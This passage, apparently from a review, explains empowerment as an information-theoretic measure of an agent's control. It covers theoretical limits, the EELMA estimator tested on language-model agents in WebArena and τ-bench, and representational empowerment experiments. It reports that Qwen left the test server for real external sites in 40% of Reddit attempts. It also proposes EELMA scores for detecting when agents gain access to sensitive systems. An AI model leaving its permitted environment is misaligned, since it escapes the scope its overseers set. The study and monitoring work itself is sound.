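Suppose an agent has two skills and two possible destinations. If each skill always reaches its own destination, the skills carry 1 bit of information and the expected return is 0.80. If each skill reaches its destination only 60% of the time, the information falls by 97%, to 0.03 bits, while the expected return falls by 80%, to 0.16. Empowerment therefore undervalues a large set of unreliable options compared with a small set of reliable ones.

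Ji and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two states. In the first, the agent can choose between two destinations and always reaches the one it chooses. In the second, it can choose among three but reaches the one it chooses 23 times in 30, as in the earlier example. The first state has more empowerment (1 bit versus 0.57), but the second has the higher expected return (0.95 versus 0.80).

These figures depend partly on the scale of the rewards, whose variance is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. If both states belonged to one environment with the same distribution of rewards, the state with two certain destinations would be slightly better, with an expected return of 0.56 standard deviations of the reward against 0.55. But if the three uncertain skills succeed 80% of the time instead, their state has 0.66 bits of empowerment and an expected return of 0.59 standard deviations,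 so the state with less empowerment is again the better one.

In continuous spaces, the link between information and return can disappear. For example, 1,024 skills might each take an agent to a different point within a centimetre of a mark on the floor. If γ is 0.9 and the sensor is exact, the skills carry 0.9 × 10 = 9 bits. If moving a metre changes the reward by at most 1, the best and worst skills differ in return by at most 0.018. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent could have unlimited empowerment within such a small area. The guarantee for finite spaces does not carry over because it allows neighbouring states to have unrelated rewards, whereas in physical tasks nearby positions usually have similar value.

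Adding noise, as Garg and colleagues do, restores some connection between information and distance, but the definition of empowerment does not specify how much noise to add.

### Tasks about something else

The guarantee also assumes that no state is more likely than another to matter. In the earlier example of the garden, kitchen and cellar, the agent learned two skills that spend equally little time in the cellar. If all later tasks reward only time in the cellar, the agent gains nothing by choosing between the skills, even though they carry 0.67 bits.

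Ji and colleagues prove that such cases exist however much information the skills carry. More generally, when rewards vary more in some directions than in others, the guarantee is proportional to their standard deviation in the direction where they vary least. If they do not vary at all in some direction, the guarantee is zero, although the agent may still do well if its skills happen to affect what the rewards depend on.

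One response is to count only control over things that tasks are likely to involve, as Ji and colleagues did in SEE, although this makes the agent's preparation less general.

Schneider and colleagues tested their grid-world agent only on moving to goal locations, and Levy and colleagues did the same with their agents.

### Control and task success in language-model agents

None of these theorems applies directly to language models that browse websites or use software tools, but researchers can still test whether models with more control also complete more tasks. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces a method for this purpose called EELMA. It measures how much information a single action carries about a later state, given the current state, and averages this over the situations the agent encounters. This is a form of effective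 empowerment that uses an action in place of a skill.

EELMA trains networks on recorded interactions to score how well a later observation fits the current one, both with and without the agent's action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action adds. The networks receive numerical summaries of the text, so they can learn to treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as the same place.

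Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values, where 1 means identical ordering. When they reworded the observations in the grid world, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that treated every new wording as a new state. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut the agents' empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and it also lowered their rewards.

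Song and colleagues then estimated empowerment in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Empowerment's rank correlation with reward was 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four kinds of site, but there was no clear relationship in online shopping. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already navigate the shop well but were limited by their reasoning about prices. Across all four kinds of site the correlation was only 0.39, though measures of variety in the agents' behaviour had weaker correlations, from −0.04 to 0.16.

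On Reddit tasks, Qwen scored about as high on empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3 but performed poorly. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test server for external sites such as the real Reddit. This gave it many more pages to reach, none of which helped with the task.

τ-bench, a test of customer service with software tools, showed another way for the measure to fail. In the airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 had estimated empowerment of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, in the same order as their rewards. In the retail tasks, where all three passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the order was reversed. The smaller models invented a variety of invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. An agent that can choose which error message it gets does have some control, but not a useful kind.

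The positive correlations have another possible explanation. Song and colleagues gave the agents goals to collect varied behaviour, but EELMA does not receive those goals. An agent's first click may predict where it ends up partly because both depend on the same hidden goal. A competent agent follows its goal more consistently, which would raise both its estimated empowerment and its reward, even if the click had little influence. The study also covers few models, all from 2024 and 2025, and none were trained to maximise empowerment. It is better evidence that empowerment is a rough indicator of ability than that seeking control prepares an agent for tasks.

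EELMA can also score individual actions. Song and colleagues changed one site so that agents had to find a username and password before they could use its administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. The estimated score averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid credentials, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Song and colleagues propose using such jumps to detect when an agent gains access to something important, without anyone having to list the dangerous actions in advance.

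### Control over an agent's own models

An agent may lose its control over one environment when it moves to another, but it can take its knowledge along. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, give the example of a Minecraft player who builds a fortress suited to a forest and then has to live in a desert. Knowing how to build with different materials would be more useful than the fortress. They therefore propose representational empowerment, which measures control over the agent's own knowledge. The channel's input is a sequence of edits U to the agent's current model M, and its output is the resulting model M′:

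representational empowerment = max over p(u) of I(U; M′ | M).

It is high when the agent can reliably turn what it knows into many different models. Zhou and colleagues presented the idea without experiments. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) tested a version that counts models as different only if they let an agent achieve different goals. Without this restriction, an agent could score well by rewriting the same knowledge in many equivalent forms.

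In the first experiment, 70 people tried to work out how changing one flask's temperature, colour or weight affected the others. At each step they chose an intervention and whether to observe its results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Fine observations distinguished more values but were noisier. Medium detail was enough for the goals people had to achieve, and they chose it 43% of the time, more than either alternative. Those who used it more also achieved more goals, though the correlation was weak (0.24). Representational empowerment predicted the choice of detail better than information gain or ordinary empowerment, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which intervention people chose.

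Dai and colleagues then simulated agents that made choices using these criteria. The F1 score combines the share of reported causal links that are real with the share of real links that the agent reports, and a perfect score is 1. The results on new tasks were as follows.

| Criterion for level of detail | Criterion for interventions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Representational empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.70 |
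| Representational empowerment | Representational empowerment | 0.59 |
| Information gain | Ordinary empowerment | 0.43 |
| Random | Ordinary empowerment | 0.38 |
| Ordinary empowerment | Ordinary empowerment | 0.12 |

Agents using ordinary empowerment did badly at choosing the level of detail because they always chose fine observations, which distinguish the most states. The points around the mark on the floor posed a similar problem, since there too the measure rewards distinctions whether or not they are useful. Agents using representational empowerment adapted better, although they did not simply pick the most reliable level. When coarse observations were the most reliable, they still chose fine ones 91% of the time if they had 1,000 interventions, enough to average out the noise. With only 20 interventions, they chose coarse ones 59% of the time.

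In the third experiment, a language model generated the concepts that an agent used for planning in two kinds of grid world. A "curator" kept a concept if it increased the share of sampled test goals the agent could achieve by more than a penalty for storing it. It kept general actions, such as getting a key before continuing, and discarded narrow ones, such as picking up an object at one particular position. In new environments, agents with the kept concepts succeeded 47% of the time in BabyAI and 48% in a game based on Zelda. Agents that kept every reliable concept succeeded 3% and 6% of the time.

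The comparison shows that selecting concepts matters a great deal, but is weaker evidence for representational empowerment itself. Dai and colleagues could not calculate a channel capacity in this experiment, so the curator counted newly achievable goals instead. Another rule that favoured broadly useful concepts might have worked just as well.

The method also depends on which goals are in the sample. One new BabyAI environment required the agent to put two pairs of objects next to each other, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. The language model's practice goals had involved only single objects or the agent's own state. Even if the model proposed "next to" as a concept, the curator had no goal that would show the concept's value.
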